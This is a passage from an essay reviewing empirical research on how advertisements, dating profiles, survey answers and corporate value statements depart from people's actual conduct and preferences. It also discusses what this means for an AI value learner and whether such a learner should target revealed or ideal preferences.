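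Advertisements can collectively misrepresent what the population values even if each one portrays its intended audience accurately. A maker of off-road vehicles, for example, wants to reach people who like mountains. If such makers placed 75% of all car advertisements, 75% of them would show adventure even if only 30% of buyers cared about it. The slant would come from who pays for advertising. A learner could correct for this if it knew which audience each advertisement addressed. With only the pooled text, its estimate would be as wrong as if every seller had misrepresented its audience.

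In *Advertising and cultural values* (1990), Pollay and Gallagher tested the notion that advertising merely mirrors society. They used content analysis to build a value profile of advertising, in effect a ranking of values by how often they appear, and compared it with the values of the general population and of heavy media users. The profile was highly consistent over time and across media, but its correlation with the values of both groups was low. They concluded that the findings seriously challenged the notion.

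Heavy media users see the most advertising, so if firms mainly shaped their messages to fit whoever was watching or reading, the profile should have matched this group better. But the customers firms most want may be people with money to spend and little time for television. The finding therefore weakens the defence based on target audiences but doesn't refute it.

*Keeping Advertising from Going Down in History — Unfairly* (Pollay, 1988) also reports some stability in the ranking of values in American print advertisements from 1900 to 1980 and television advertisements from the 1970s. Readers in 1910 and viewers in 1975 had different worries, so the similarity in ranking probably owes a good deal to things that advertisements have in common, such as the need to praise a product in a small space. More data doesn't average out this kind of shared slant.

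A developer can measure the slant of advertisements once and reuse the correction only if the relation between advertisements and buyers stays constant. A stable profile of advertisements isn't enough to show that it has. Suppose car advertisements keep showing adventure 75% of the time while the share of adventure-minded buyers rises from 30% to 50%. The multiplier on the odds falls from 7 to 3, but a learner that still divides by 7 would go on reporting 30%.

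Advertisements could be a fair guide to how people would like to live even if they are a poor guide to how people do live. The historian Roland Marchand, whom O'Driscoll discusses, asked whether someone studying old advertisements would learn the truth about an era's wealth, class and gender roles. He thought that advertisements showing scenes from life were closer to "social fantasy" than to social reality, but that they might reveal what people broadly wanted, or at least what advertisers thought people would respond to. Advertisements would be useful evidence of ideal preferences in the first case, but in the second they would be evidence of advertisers' opinions, which, as the previous section showed, are often no better than chance.

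### What people say should be, and what they say is

The marketing writer Marieke de Mooij distinguishes the desirable, which is what people think ought to be valued, from the desired, which is what they want for themselves. A man may believe that people should be modest and still want a car that the neighbours will notice. De Mooij also describes a "value paradox", in which people value what they do not have.

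In *Cultural meaning, advertising and national culture*, Czarnecka, Brennan and Keles (2018) tested a related idea in England, Hungary, Ireland and Poland. They used scores from GLOBE, a research programme that surveyed 62 societies on nine dimensions of culture. For each dimension, GLOBE gives a country a "Society Practices" score, based on how respondents say things are, and a "Society Values" score, based on how they say things should be. Since advertising is supposed to be aspirational, the researchers expected its appeals to follow the "Society Values" scores more closely.

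They collected 847 different full-page advertisements over one year from the best-selling weekly television guide in each country. Two coders born and living in each country recorded which appeals its advertisements contained, and agreement between coders (kappa) ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Czarnecka and colleagues had linked 22 of Pollay's appeals to eight of GLOBE's dimensions. For the ninth, gender egalitarianism, coders looked for men and women in equal roles, such as a man looking after children or a woman as the expert.

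The table gives the lowest and highest national figures for each dimension, starting with what respondents most thought there should be.

| GLOBE dimension | What coders counted | "Should be" score (1 to 7) | Advertisements containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | effective, technology, productivity, wisdom, convenient | 5.90–6.12 | 52.9–75.3% |
| In-group collectivism | family, community | 5.54–5.74 | 13.1–20.0% |
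| Humane orientation | nurturance, succorance (receiving care), morality | 5.30–5.48 | 2.8–10.6% |
| Future orientation | durable, modern | 5.06–5.70 | 14.5–34.4% |
| Gender egalitarianism | men and women in similar roles | 4.52–5.17 | 1.8–14.6% |
| Institutional collectivism | affiliation | 4.22–4.59 | 10.2–31.6% |
| Uncertainty avoidance | safety, neat | 4.02–4.71 | 3.9–13.5% |
| Assertiveness | healthy, security | 3.35–3.99 | 7.2–34.0% |
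| Power distance | dear, maturity, status, vain, distinctive | 2.49–3.12 | 15.2–46.7% |

For each dimension, Czarnecka and colleagues used a country's two scores to predict whether an advertisement would contain a matching appeal. Higher "should be" scores went with more frequent appeals on four of the nine dimensions: assertiveness, institutional collectivism, power distance and humane orientation. But equal portrayals were less common where people said there should be more gender equality. Higher "as is" scores never significantly predicted more frequent appeals, and for performance and future orientation they predicted less frequent ones. As one would expect from the value paradox, Hungarians gave their country the lowest score for rewarding performance, and 75% of Hungarian advertisements made a performance appeal, against 53% to 56% elsewhere. Neither score significantly predicted appeals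 to in-group collectivism or uncertainty avoidance.

This looks like modest support for the idea that advertisements show how people think things should be, but it is weaker than one might expect from 847 advertisements. Every advertisement from Poland has the same two Polish scores attached to it, so for comparing cultures the sample amounts to four cases. Czarnecka and colleagues cite researchers who recommend using at least 20 countries.

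Assertiveness, one of the apparent successes, shows how fragile the results are. Each extra point on the "should be" scale seemed to multiply the odds of an assertive appeal by 403, with a 95% interval from 10 to about 16,000. But Ireland and Poland were only 0.09 points apart, at 3.99 and 3.90, and the appeals appeared in 34% of Irish advertisements and 7% of Polish ones. GLOBE puts all four countries in the same band on this scale, and it regards differences in score within a band as not meaningful. Irish advertisements evidently differed in some way, but the difference may have had little to do with assertiveness, since the coders were counting appeals to health and security.

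The multiplier for humane orientation, 174, is also less impressive than it looks, because it applies to a difference of one full point. The four countries' scores differ by at most 0.18 points, which on the same estimate multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Across all nine dimensions, the two scores together accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in whether an advertisement contained an appeal, on the measure Czarnecka and colleagues used.

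Their figures also allow a comparison they did not make, which is closer to Pollay and Gallagher's. One can rank the nine dimensions within each country by how much respondents said there should be of each, then by how often advertisements appealed to it. The two rankings correlate at about 0.4 in England, 0.2 in Poland, 0.1 in Hungary and zero in Ireland. Using the "as is" scores instead gives correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. These numbers are rough because GLOBE did not design its scores for comparing one dimension with another. Performance orientation also had five appeals assigned to it and institutional collectivism had one, which affects how often each could appear. Still, the results agree with the low correlation that Pollay and Gallagher found in North America.

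Power distance lowers the correlations most. People in all four countries gave it the lowest "should be" score of the nine, meaning they thought there should be little inequality of status. Yet 15% of advertisements in England and nearly half in Ireland and Poland appealed to expense, status, vanity or distinction. The reverse was true of humane orientation, as people rated kindness and generosity highly but hardly any advertisements mentioned them.

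The advertisements may not be responsible for all of this gap. GLOBE's "should be" questions measure the desirable, and its "as is" questions measure what respondents think other people do. Neither set measures what respondents want for themselves, which de Mooij calls the "desired" and which is the closest of the three to actual preferences. If many people disapprove of status in general but enjoy having some, advertisements for expensive watches could be better evidence of their preferences than their survey answers. The kindness result could also arise because few firms sell products that make buyers kinder.

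### Comparing one country with another

Advertisements may still show how two countries differ if sellers in both distort to the same degree. Across many studies, advertisements, popular texts and other public products of Western countries (mostly the United States) are more individualistic and less collectivistic than those of Korea, Japan, China and Mexico, as most cultural psychologists would have expected.

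The evidence that advertising reflects culture is weaker when researchers make many specific predictions. Czarnecka and colleagues mention a study of 23 countries that found strong support for the differences it expected in advertising messages. But they also mention a study of 11 countries, by Albers-Miller and Gelb, in which only 10 of 30 predicted relationships between culture and advertising held. In Czarnecka and colleagues' own data, Poland and Hungary, which GLOBE places in the same cultural cluster, differed significantly on six of the nine kinds of appeal, as did England and Ireland, which share another cluster.

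Lerman and Callow point out in *Content Analysis In Crosscultural Advertising Research* that researchers in this field generally assume, "rightly or wrongly", that advertisements reflect the values of the target market. This assumption makes it hard to tell why a predicted difference doesn't appear. The survey may have measured the culture badly, the coders may have linked the wrong appeals to it, or sellers may have ignored it. A value learner would make the same assumption if it treated national differences in advertising as differences in what people want.

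### Mirror or mould

Scholars have long disputed whether advertising reflects a society's values or shapes them. The best evidence that it reflects them concerns gender roles. Stereotyped portrayals of men and women in advertising have declined, almost entirely because of changes in countries with what researchers call high masculinity, where people prize competition and expect men and women to behave differently. Statistical models that allow influence in both directions indicate that changes in society alter advertising, not the other way round.

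This is evidence against the view that advertising drives social change, at least on gender, but it doesn't show that advertisements are accurate. Suppose advertisers show women in professional jobs at a quarter of the true odds. If women's real share of such jobs rises from 20% to 50%, their share in advertisements rises from 6% to 20%. The advertisements follow the change in society, so a learner could use them to detect its direction, but it would greatly underestimate women's share throughout.

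Advertisements may also lag behind social change. *The changing roles of gender in advertising* reports that women's status had been changing for a significant time before advertisements showed them in professional roles and as voices of authority. Czarnecka and colleagues cite an analysis of television advertisements from 13 countries that found stereotypes in all of them, and no measure of a country's gender equality explained how common the stereotypes were. So the evidence that advertisements reflect society is stronger for changes over time than for differences between places. This is a problem for a value learner whose training data comes mostly from the present.

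The society around Irish television advertising changed in a similar way. O'Driscoll analysed 214 archived commercials from the 1960s to the 1980s, using adaptations of Pollay's method. Enjoyment and leisure was the most common value, followed by success and status, then modernity and technology. Ireland was then leaving behind decades of protectionism and looking abroad, and commercials about foreign holidays and new appliances fit that change. O'Driscoll adds that life in Ireland was more mixed than this, and suggests that the commercials reflected "a marketable version of society". A learner trained on them would have learned that the country was modernising, but much less about people who could not afford what was advertised.

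The claim that advertising shapes people's values is harder to test. Pollay and Gallagher thought that advertisements can influence attitudes and preferences, partly by repeating common themes across thousands of messages. But they also considered it very hard to establish that the values in advertisements strengthen the same values in society. *Advertising as Capitalist Realism* suggests that advertising may shape people's sense of values even where it does little to change what they buy, in which case sales figures would not show the effect.

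The dispute matters for measuring distortion because, if advertising shapes people's values, it also changes the benchmark. If years of advertising persuaded the public to care more about status, survey responses would move closer to the values shown in advertisements, and the measured gap would shrink. A developer might conclude that advertisements had been reliable all along, when they had actually changed the values of the people surveyed. Comparing advertisements with surveys cannot settle whether a system should then learn the new preference or the old one.

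### The public changes too

The values people report change even without such an influence. The University of Oregon's *Americans want self-respect, more than ever* (2010) compares surveys from 1976, 1986 and 2007. The desire for self-respect had risen significantly over the previous two decades, while the needs for security and for a sense of belonging had declined over the previous three. The same advertisement could therefore match the public's reported values more closely in one decade than in another. Anyone correcting a corpus that spans forty years would need more than one benchmark for those values.

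Part of the change may come from the method, since the 2007 survey was conducted on the web and the 1976 and 1986 surveys could not have been. People also tend to give survey answers that make them look good, such as saying they want self-respect. The Oregon researchers interpreted the trend as a shift from wanting what people lack to strengthening what they already have. That interpretation fits poorly with de Mooij's value paradox, and with any rule that has a learner treat advertisements as a list of what people lack.

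The advertisements in these studies come from print and television and are old compared with a current training corpus. Onay's sample, from four randomly chosen months of 2007, displayed modernity, youth and mildness most often, and the values varied with the type of product. Czarnecka and colleagues recommend extending such counts to online advertising and social media. Coding would be harder there because a picture can be both an advertisement and self-presentation, as when an influencer is paid to post a photograph from a hotel balcony. A coder who marks that photograph "status" must still decide whether status is what the hotel sells, what the influencer wants, or what the followers are supposed to envy.

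## Profiles, surveys and corporate statements compared with conduct

The surveys used as a benchmark for advertisements are partly self-presentation too, since people know that somebody will read their answers. A firmer test of the first link, that such media depart from actual preferences, would compare what a person or organisation presents with an independent record of the truth about them. Few researchers have collected both. Those few mostly checked facts and behaviour, such as a person's weight or whether they voted, and relied on other people's reports for anything closer to a preference. Their work doesn't test whether a model trained on such material would learn the errors.

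### Dating profiles

In *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008) checked the online dating profiles of 40 men and 40 women in New York. They advertised a study of self-presentation, without mentioning deception, and downloaded the profiles before the volunteers arrived. Each volunteer first rated the accuracy of every item in their profile from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured height and weight, without shoes or coats, and read age from a driving licence. They allowed half an inch in height and five pounds in weight for rounding and normal fluctuation, but no margin for age.

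| | Profiles that were wrong | Average error in either direction | Men's profiles, on average | Women's profiles, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 48% | 0.77 inches | 0.51 inches too tall | 0.17 inches too tall |
| Weight | 60% | 9.0 pounds | 2.8 pounds too light | 8.5 pounds too light |
| Age | 19% | 0.55 years | 0.51 years too young | 0.37 years too young |

81% of the daters had at least one of the three wrong. Most exaggerated slightly, but a few did so by as much as three inches or 35 pounds. Toma and colleagues suggest that people remember and retell the large exaggerations, which could be one reason 86% of online daters in an earlier survey thought others misrepresent their looks.

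A learner could recover the truth about these three items fairly well. Statistical models that predicted the measured figure from the profile figure and the person's sex explained 95% or 96% of the variation. Tall people still reported greater heights than short people, even if both added a little.

Toma and colleagues think the errors were deliberate, because they tended to be flattering and because people whose profiles were further off rated them as less accurate. The flattering direction rules out random measurement error, but vain people who sincerely believed their profiles would err the same way. The correlation between error and self-rated accuracy was strong for age (−0.73) but weak for weight (−0.30) and height (−0.22), so some daters may not have known their own measurements. Anchor data collected by asking people in confidence could correct deliberate lies, but it would still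 contain any sincere mistakes.

The sample may also be more honest than daters in general. Of the 479 people who signed up, 251 met the criteria and 84 came to the laboratory, and those who had lied the most had good reason not to come.

Height and weight aren't preferences, and for interests, smoking and drinking, the researchers had only the daters' own accuracy ratings, which averaged 4.59 out of 5. Counting inaccuracies also misses selective truth-telling, as when someone who hikes twice a year lists hiking as an interest.

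### Answers about voting

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. Researchers often study it by asking Americans whether they voted, because official records list who did. In 2012, the turnout reported in face-to-face interviews for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, was at least 13 percentage points above the real rate among eligible voters. Some nonvoters may have claimed to have voted, but nonvoters may also have been less willing to take part, and the interview itself may have prompted some people to vote. Comparisons of two large election surveys with a national file of more than 180 million voter records suggest that false claims account for most of the gap.

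*Validation* reports the first such comparison to cover all fifty states. Politically engaged nonvoters with the resources that usually go with voting consistently claimed to have voted. Checks on other answers, including race and party, found misreporting only where one answer was more socially desirable than another.

Because some groups misreport more than others, the errors also distort the differences between voters and nonvoters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people voted, and 400 of the voters and 100 of the nonvoters follow politics closely. If half of those 100 nonvoters falsely say they voted, reported turnout rises only from 60% to 65%. But the share of reported nonvoters who follow politics closely falls from 25% to 14%, while the share among reported voters rises slightly, from 67% to 69%. A learner would conclude that interest in politics leads to voting more reliably than it does, and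 adjusting the overall turnout figure wouldn't correct this. The false claims do carry some information about ideal preferences, since a person who lies about voting probably thinks they ought to have voted.

*Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* questions whether official records are a better guide than people's own answers. It reports that several apparently workable methods of matching respondents to government records produce severe underestimates. The objection is serious because if the matching misses a voter who has moved or whose name is misspelled, that person will look exactly like an engaged nonvoter who lies. *Validation* rules out faulty registration records as the explanation for its findings, but a good record can still be hard to match. The 13-point excess comes from comparing two totals, which requires no matching. The survey figure was therefore certainly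 too high, and the dispute is about how much of the excess is due to lying.

### What friends and classmates don't show

No official record exists of how people feel, so Alexander Jordan and colleagues used people's own reports as the benchmark in *Misery has more company than people think* (2011) and asked how well others could guess them. In the first study, described by Jarrett in *Other people may experience more misery than you realise* (2011), 63 undergraduates recalled recent good and bad experiences. The bad ones, such as an argument or a romantic rejection, had happened in private more often than the good ones, such as a party, and the students had more often tried to hide how they felt about them.

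Another 80 students reported how often they had had the most common of these experiences in the previous two weeks, and estimated how often their peers had. They underestimated their peers' bad experiences by 17% on average and overestimated the good ones by 5.6%. In a further study, more than 200 students rated their emotions over a term with the help of weekly blogs, and even their close friends or partners thought they were happier than they reported. The students' efforts to suppress negative emotions partly explained this error.

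Much like a value learner, these students had to infer other people's lives from what those people let them see. They knew they hid their own unhappiness but didn't allow enough for others doing the same. Jordan and colleagues relate this to a known tendency to overlook how the situation influences other people's behaviour. The benchmark is imperfect because students may also have understated their bad experiences on the questionnaire, in which case the true gap would be wider than 17%.

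*Home alone* (2017) reports a similar pattern in 11 studies with 3,293 people, most of whom thought that others led richer and more active social lives than they did. Some of them may have been right, because a few very sociable people can raise the average above what most people experience. These very sociable people are also the ones others see most often at parties. A training corpus could overrepresent them in the same way if they also post the most.

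People make the opposite error when judging how strongly others feel. In *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2025) report seven studies with 2,866 participants in which people rated others' emotions, especially negative ones, as more intense than those others rated their own. This held for text, video and live conversation, and for romantic partners as well as strangers. *The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), which repeated two of Jordan and colleagues' studies, reports that people underestimate how common others' emotions are but overestimate how intense they are. A learner that raised all its estimates of distress to account for hidden unhappiness could therefore judge openly expressed distress less accurately.

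### Different values in different relationships

Apart from reporting bias, private messages are flawed as anchor data because people tailor how they present themselves to each friend and relative. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied 79 chat logs from 18 people. A language model rated each conversation for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, power, security and benevolence. The researchers combined the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship.

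They then tested whether the values in a conversation they had set aside could identify which relationship it came from. The method was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The values people expressed therefore varied with the relationship, but the profiles overlapped a good deal. Before seeing any results, participants also said whether they showed more of a particular value in one relationship than in another. When they had a view, it matched the system's finding 71.2% of the time. The questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones might well be lower.

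One participant's chats showed more power and less benevolence in a group project they led than in one where they were an ordinary member. Another scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, as expected from the group's topic. A third said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. One participant texted his friends but called his father about anything serious, so the most important conversations with his father left no text.

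Koo and colleagues don't treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, and they warn against assuming that what people express is just a noisy measure of an underlying trait. This is a problem for the formula dᵢ = v + b + eᵢ, which assumes that every document reflects the same underlying want v and the same slant b. Each audience may have its own b, and for some values there may be no single v. An assistant helping to run a project might do best with the person's project profile. Averaging all their profiles would describe no actual person, and pooling all their messages would give the most weight to the audience they write to most.

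The study has no record of how participants behaved, and most of them were young and university-educated. They chose which chats to share, and several people in the pilot sessions admitted holding back sensitive ones. The study gives good reason to doubt that private text is a uniform benchmark, but it can't show which chats come closest to what people want.

### Company values and employees' ratings

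In *The Value of Corporate Values*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and found that 85% advertised corporate values. They sorted the values into nine groups. Innovation appeared on 80% of the websites, and integrity and respect on 70% each.

For 197 of the companies, the researchers also had anonymous employee questionnaires from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers. They compared a company's claim to value safety, for example, with how strongly its employees agreed that it was a physically safe place to work. Employees' ratings of a value had essentially no correlation with whether the company advertised it. The same was true of managers' ratings, which makes it less likely that managers held the values but failed to pass them on to ordinary staff.

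However, the questionnaire may not have measured the nine values separately. Employees' scores for each value correlated with their overall opinion of the company at between 0.83 and 0.96, so the scores may mostly measure whether people like working there. If so, a company that is good at teamwork but careless about safety would hardly stand out. Companies also had to apply to be rated, so the sample probably favours those that care about their staff. As Guiso and colleagues point out, a company might also not advertise a value it practises if its customers have no interest in it.

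In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found no detectable link between the values companies advertised on their websites and their profitability, stock-market valuation or number of class-action lawsuits. However, companies that spent more on research and development were more likely to advertise innovation. Customers were also more satisfied with companies that advertised integrity, perhaps because the websites were written with customers in mind. The published version (2015) concludes that proclaimed values "appear irrelevant" to performance.

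Employees' opinion of their managers' integrity was more informative than the values companies advertised. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on it had a market value, relative to their assets, that was 0.19 standard deviations higher. Success may also make employees think better of their managers, so this doesn't prove that integrity raises market value. Guiso and colleagues offer one explanation for the weak results on advertised values: they are "cheap talk", because honest and dishonest companies can both easily claim integrity.

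Sustainability claims seem to have a similar weakness. Enterprise Engagement's *Study of Glassdoor Reviews Finds Strong Evidence of Widespread Greenwashing* describes an analysis of employees' anonymous reviews of their employers. The reviewers' accounts of a company's environmental, social and governance record correlated only weakly with its stated policies. Low-cost policy changes had no effect on employees' views, while more expensive ones did. The weak correlation doesn't by itself prove that the policies are false, because employees can observe harassment or unfair pay but many know little about their company's emissions. The difference between low-cost and expensive changes is stronger evidence. A value learner might reasonably give more weight to statements that would hurt the speaker if they were false.

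### Does checking limit exaggeration?

People who use dating sites usually hope to meet, and a date will notice if someone is three inches shorter than their profile says, but not if the difference is half an inch. Toma and colleagues argue that this keeps exaggeration small. Among daters who misstated their height, the average error was about 2% of their real height, which would be hard to notice in person.

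Other results from the same study fit this explanation less well. Daters rated their photographs the least accurate part of their profiles, at 4.28 out of 5, although a photograph is the first thing a date can check. Photographs are easy to flatter through pose and lighting, and it is hard to define an inaccurate one. Daters misstated their age least, although a date would struggle to notice a difference of a year or two. Daters who posted a photograph did rate their profiles as more accurate than those who didn't (4.79 compared with 4.62), and the more acquaintances knew about the profile, the more accurate daters said the photograph was. But honest people may be more willing to post photographs and tell their friends about their profiles.

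Conscience may limit exaggeration even where nobody can check. Toma and colleagues cite experiments by Mazar and Ariely in which people could cheat on a test with no chance of being caught. Participants cheated by only a fraction of the possible amount, perhaps because a small lie let them keep thinking of themselves as honest.

How much people exaggerate also depends on the question. Someone can misstate their weight by four pounds, but an answer about whether they voted is either true or false. Profiles contain both kinds of claim. "Gym five days a week" leaves room to round up from three, whereas "vegetarian" leaves much less. People also need a motive to misreport. Interviewers usually don't verify race or party on the spot, just as they don't verify voting, yet *Validation* found misreporting only on answers that could gain social approval.

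People with a reason to lie probably tell fewer large lies when they expect checking to expose them. That would fit the contrast between dating profiles, which stayed close to the truth, and corporate claims of integrity, which outsiders can hardly test. But they differ in many other ways, and none of these researchers randomly varied how easily an audience could check a claim.

### One correction or several?

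The usual statistical correction predicts the truth from what a person or company displays:

estimate = average truth + r × (s_truth / s_display) × (display − average display)

Here r is the correlation between truth and display, and the two s terms are their standard deviations. For weight in dating profiles, r is close to 1, so the correction mostly shifts each figure by a few pounds. For corporate values, r is close to 0, so the last term nearly vanishes. The best estimate of how safe a company's employees feel is then close to the average for all companies, regardless of what the company claims on its website. A correction suited to dating profiles would leave the corporate claims almost unchanged.

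Even within dating profiles, a correction improves averages more than individual figures. Women's profiles understated their weight by 8.5 pounds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9 pounds. Adding 8.5 pounds to every woman's figure would remove the average error but reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error for one woman only from about 12 pounds to 9. Adding the average for both sexes, about 5.6 pounds, would leave women's figures nearly three pounds too low on average and men's nearly three pounds too high.

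The dating study gives little support for estimating how much each person exaggerates and applying that estimate to everything they write. People who misstated one of the three items by a lot were no more likely to misstate another by a lot. People's words can also understate their values. One participant in *Value Faces* said that he and a close friend would get on better if they were "less benevolent" to each other, because they showed affection by teasing. A learner that read his teasing messages literally would underestimate how much he cared, and assuming that everyone exaggerates their kindness would make the estimate worse.

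So each kind of text probably needs its own anchor data, and often each kind of claim within it does too. A small sample can be enough for a simple average. Measurements of about 40 women were enough to estimate how much they understated their weight on average, to within roughly three pounds. But these women expected to meet their readers, and Toma and colleagues leave open whether people are as accurate on sites where no meeting will follow. A developer working with social network profiles would therefore need new measurements.

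## Whether a value learner should learn wants or ideals

Whether the gap between the gym member's profile ("five days a week") and the entrance log (two visits in March) counts as an error depends on what the value learner is meant to learn. A bathroom scale can check the weight on a dating profile, but it is harder to say whether the gym profile or the log is the better guide to what the member wants. Correcting the profile to match the log would improve forecasts of attendance, but it would be a mistake if the assistant's job were to help the member live up to the profile. The first link in the argument, that such media depart from actual preferences, therefore matters most if a value learner should be learning actual preferences.

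### What to serve

The simplest answer is to serve the preferences people reveal by choosing. In the 1930s and 1940s, the economist Paul Samuelson developed a way to infer preferences from purchases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds the same assumption in much of machine learning, including recommender systems that treat whatever a user is most likely to engage with as what the user finds most rewarding. People live with the consequences of their choices, and relying on those choices spares anyone from deciding what is good for somebody else. But treating choices as a measure of a person's good is a further step, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) summarises two common objections to it. People may be misinformed, and they may have adapted their preferences to poor circumstances.

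Philosophers who favour informed or reflective preferences disagree about what these are. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of him with full information and no errors of reasoning would want him to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, the traveller's good is what this version of him would want him to want in his actual situation.

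Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) concerns second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants that desire not to determine what he does. Frankfurt was analysing what makes someone a person, not proposing a theory of welfare, but his distinction captures much of what people mean by an ideal. He also noted that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. Similarly, someone may like the idea of loving dawn workouts without wanting to get up at dawn.

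In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes only to the extent that they agreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice.

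These accounts require different evidence. The gym member's profile, if sincere, might reveal the kind of wish Frankfurt describes. But the traveller wouldn't mention clear fluids in anything he wrote about himself, because he doesn't know he needs them. Railton's adviser would have to know some medicine to recommend them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target altogether. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with context and over time. Aiming at informed preferences helps when someone changes their mind by learning something, but not when their preferences drift, when they deliberately take up a new way of life, or when they adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, since the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards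 for its role, negotiated by the people affected. A good general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values, avoid manipulating those values, and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option.

Such an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so misreading advertisements could still do harm. The standards also need interpreting. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes the related position that systems should aim at what the affected parties would agree to, and use less demanding approximations when working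 out a full agreement would take too many resources.

### The case against treating conduct as the truth

Someone at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this example into a model of an online platform. The model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so that any harm comes from how it interprets their behaviour.

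The model's user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and looks at one item after another. While the reflective side is still interested, it gains an average value v from each item. After each item, its interest survives with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of doing something else with the time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, which moves on to the next one before the reflective side can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The average session then has

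length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective side wanted. The second covers the extra items that impulse adds, which bring no value and use up time. If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. The platform can change its content in two ways, and each triples the session:

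| Content | q | p | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds reflective interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. The car market had a similar ambiguity, since several combinations of buyers and sellers produced the same advertisements, but here the behavior itself is ambiguous.

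Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user a net benefit of exactly zero. In the example, this happens at p = 0.8. Any further increase makes the user quit, so engagement rises steadily up to that point and then collapses.

The paper's more general result gives two reasons why the most engaging content may not be the most beneficial. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best policy. The model therefore supports taking conduct at face value for content that is not very moreish, which the paper compares to salad, but not for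 moreish content, which it compares to chips.

A small survey could help distinguish the content in the table's second row from that in the third. People would report more benefit from longer sessions with the second row's content, while with the third row's, reported benefit would start to fall beyond some session length. The decision to open the app is also better evidence than the decision to keep scrolling, because in the model the reflective side alone decides whether to open the app.

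Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the reflective side in their model is right. They call its preferences the person's "actual" preferences, although these are closer to what philosophers call ideal preferences. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is well spent could accept all the mathematics and still reject that label. The model also gives no reason to trust the preferences people display to others, since its reflective side has no audience.

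### Films for later and films for tonight

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found a conflict of this kind in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep up to three films at a time, with no late fees, and listed the films they wanted next. They therefore chose films in advance, then decided which to watch once they had them at home. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), the researchers predicted that people would put off films they felt they should watch in favour of films they wanted to watch.

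They had 145 American volunteers rate films on both qualities, and used the ratings to estimate a "should minus want" score for all 17,258 films in the company's library. A wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, scored highest. The rental data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months of 2006.

Customers kept the worthier films slightly longer. They kept films 2% longer for each standard deviation increase in the score, and the model predicted that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films in succession, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the worthier film came first and 11.3% if it came second. These figures probably understate the effect, because the second film sometimes arrived after the customer had watched the first. The records show only when films went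 out and came back, not how many were returned unwatched.

Milkman and colleagues found that the delay shrank as customers gained experience, by about two-fifths for each standard deviation increase in the number of films rented. This is evidence against the explanation that customers were sensibly saving worthy films for the right mood. Experienced customers didn't rent fewer worthy films, which suggests that they had learned to stop putting them off. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned films out of order, 64.5% said the other film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they had been saving the worthier one.

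The result is rather encouraging for a value learner. Customers planned their rentals with little audience to impress, and they returned most pairs in the order they had received them. An ideal that someone acts on in private may be a tolerable guide to how they behave.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a system recommends what people would ideally want to read. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each rated 42 of the articles. From the remaining ten, the system randomly gave each participant either the article it predicted they would actually most want to read,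 the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

The relevant comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they chose it.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
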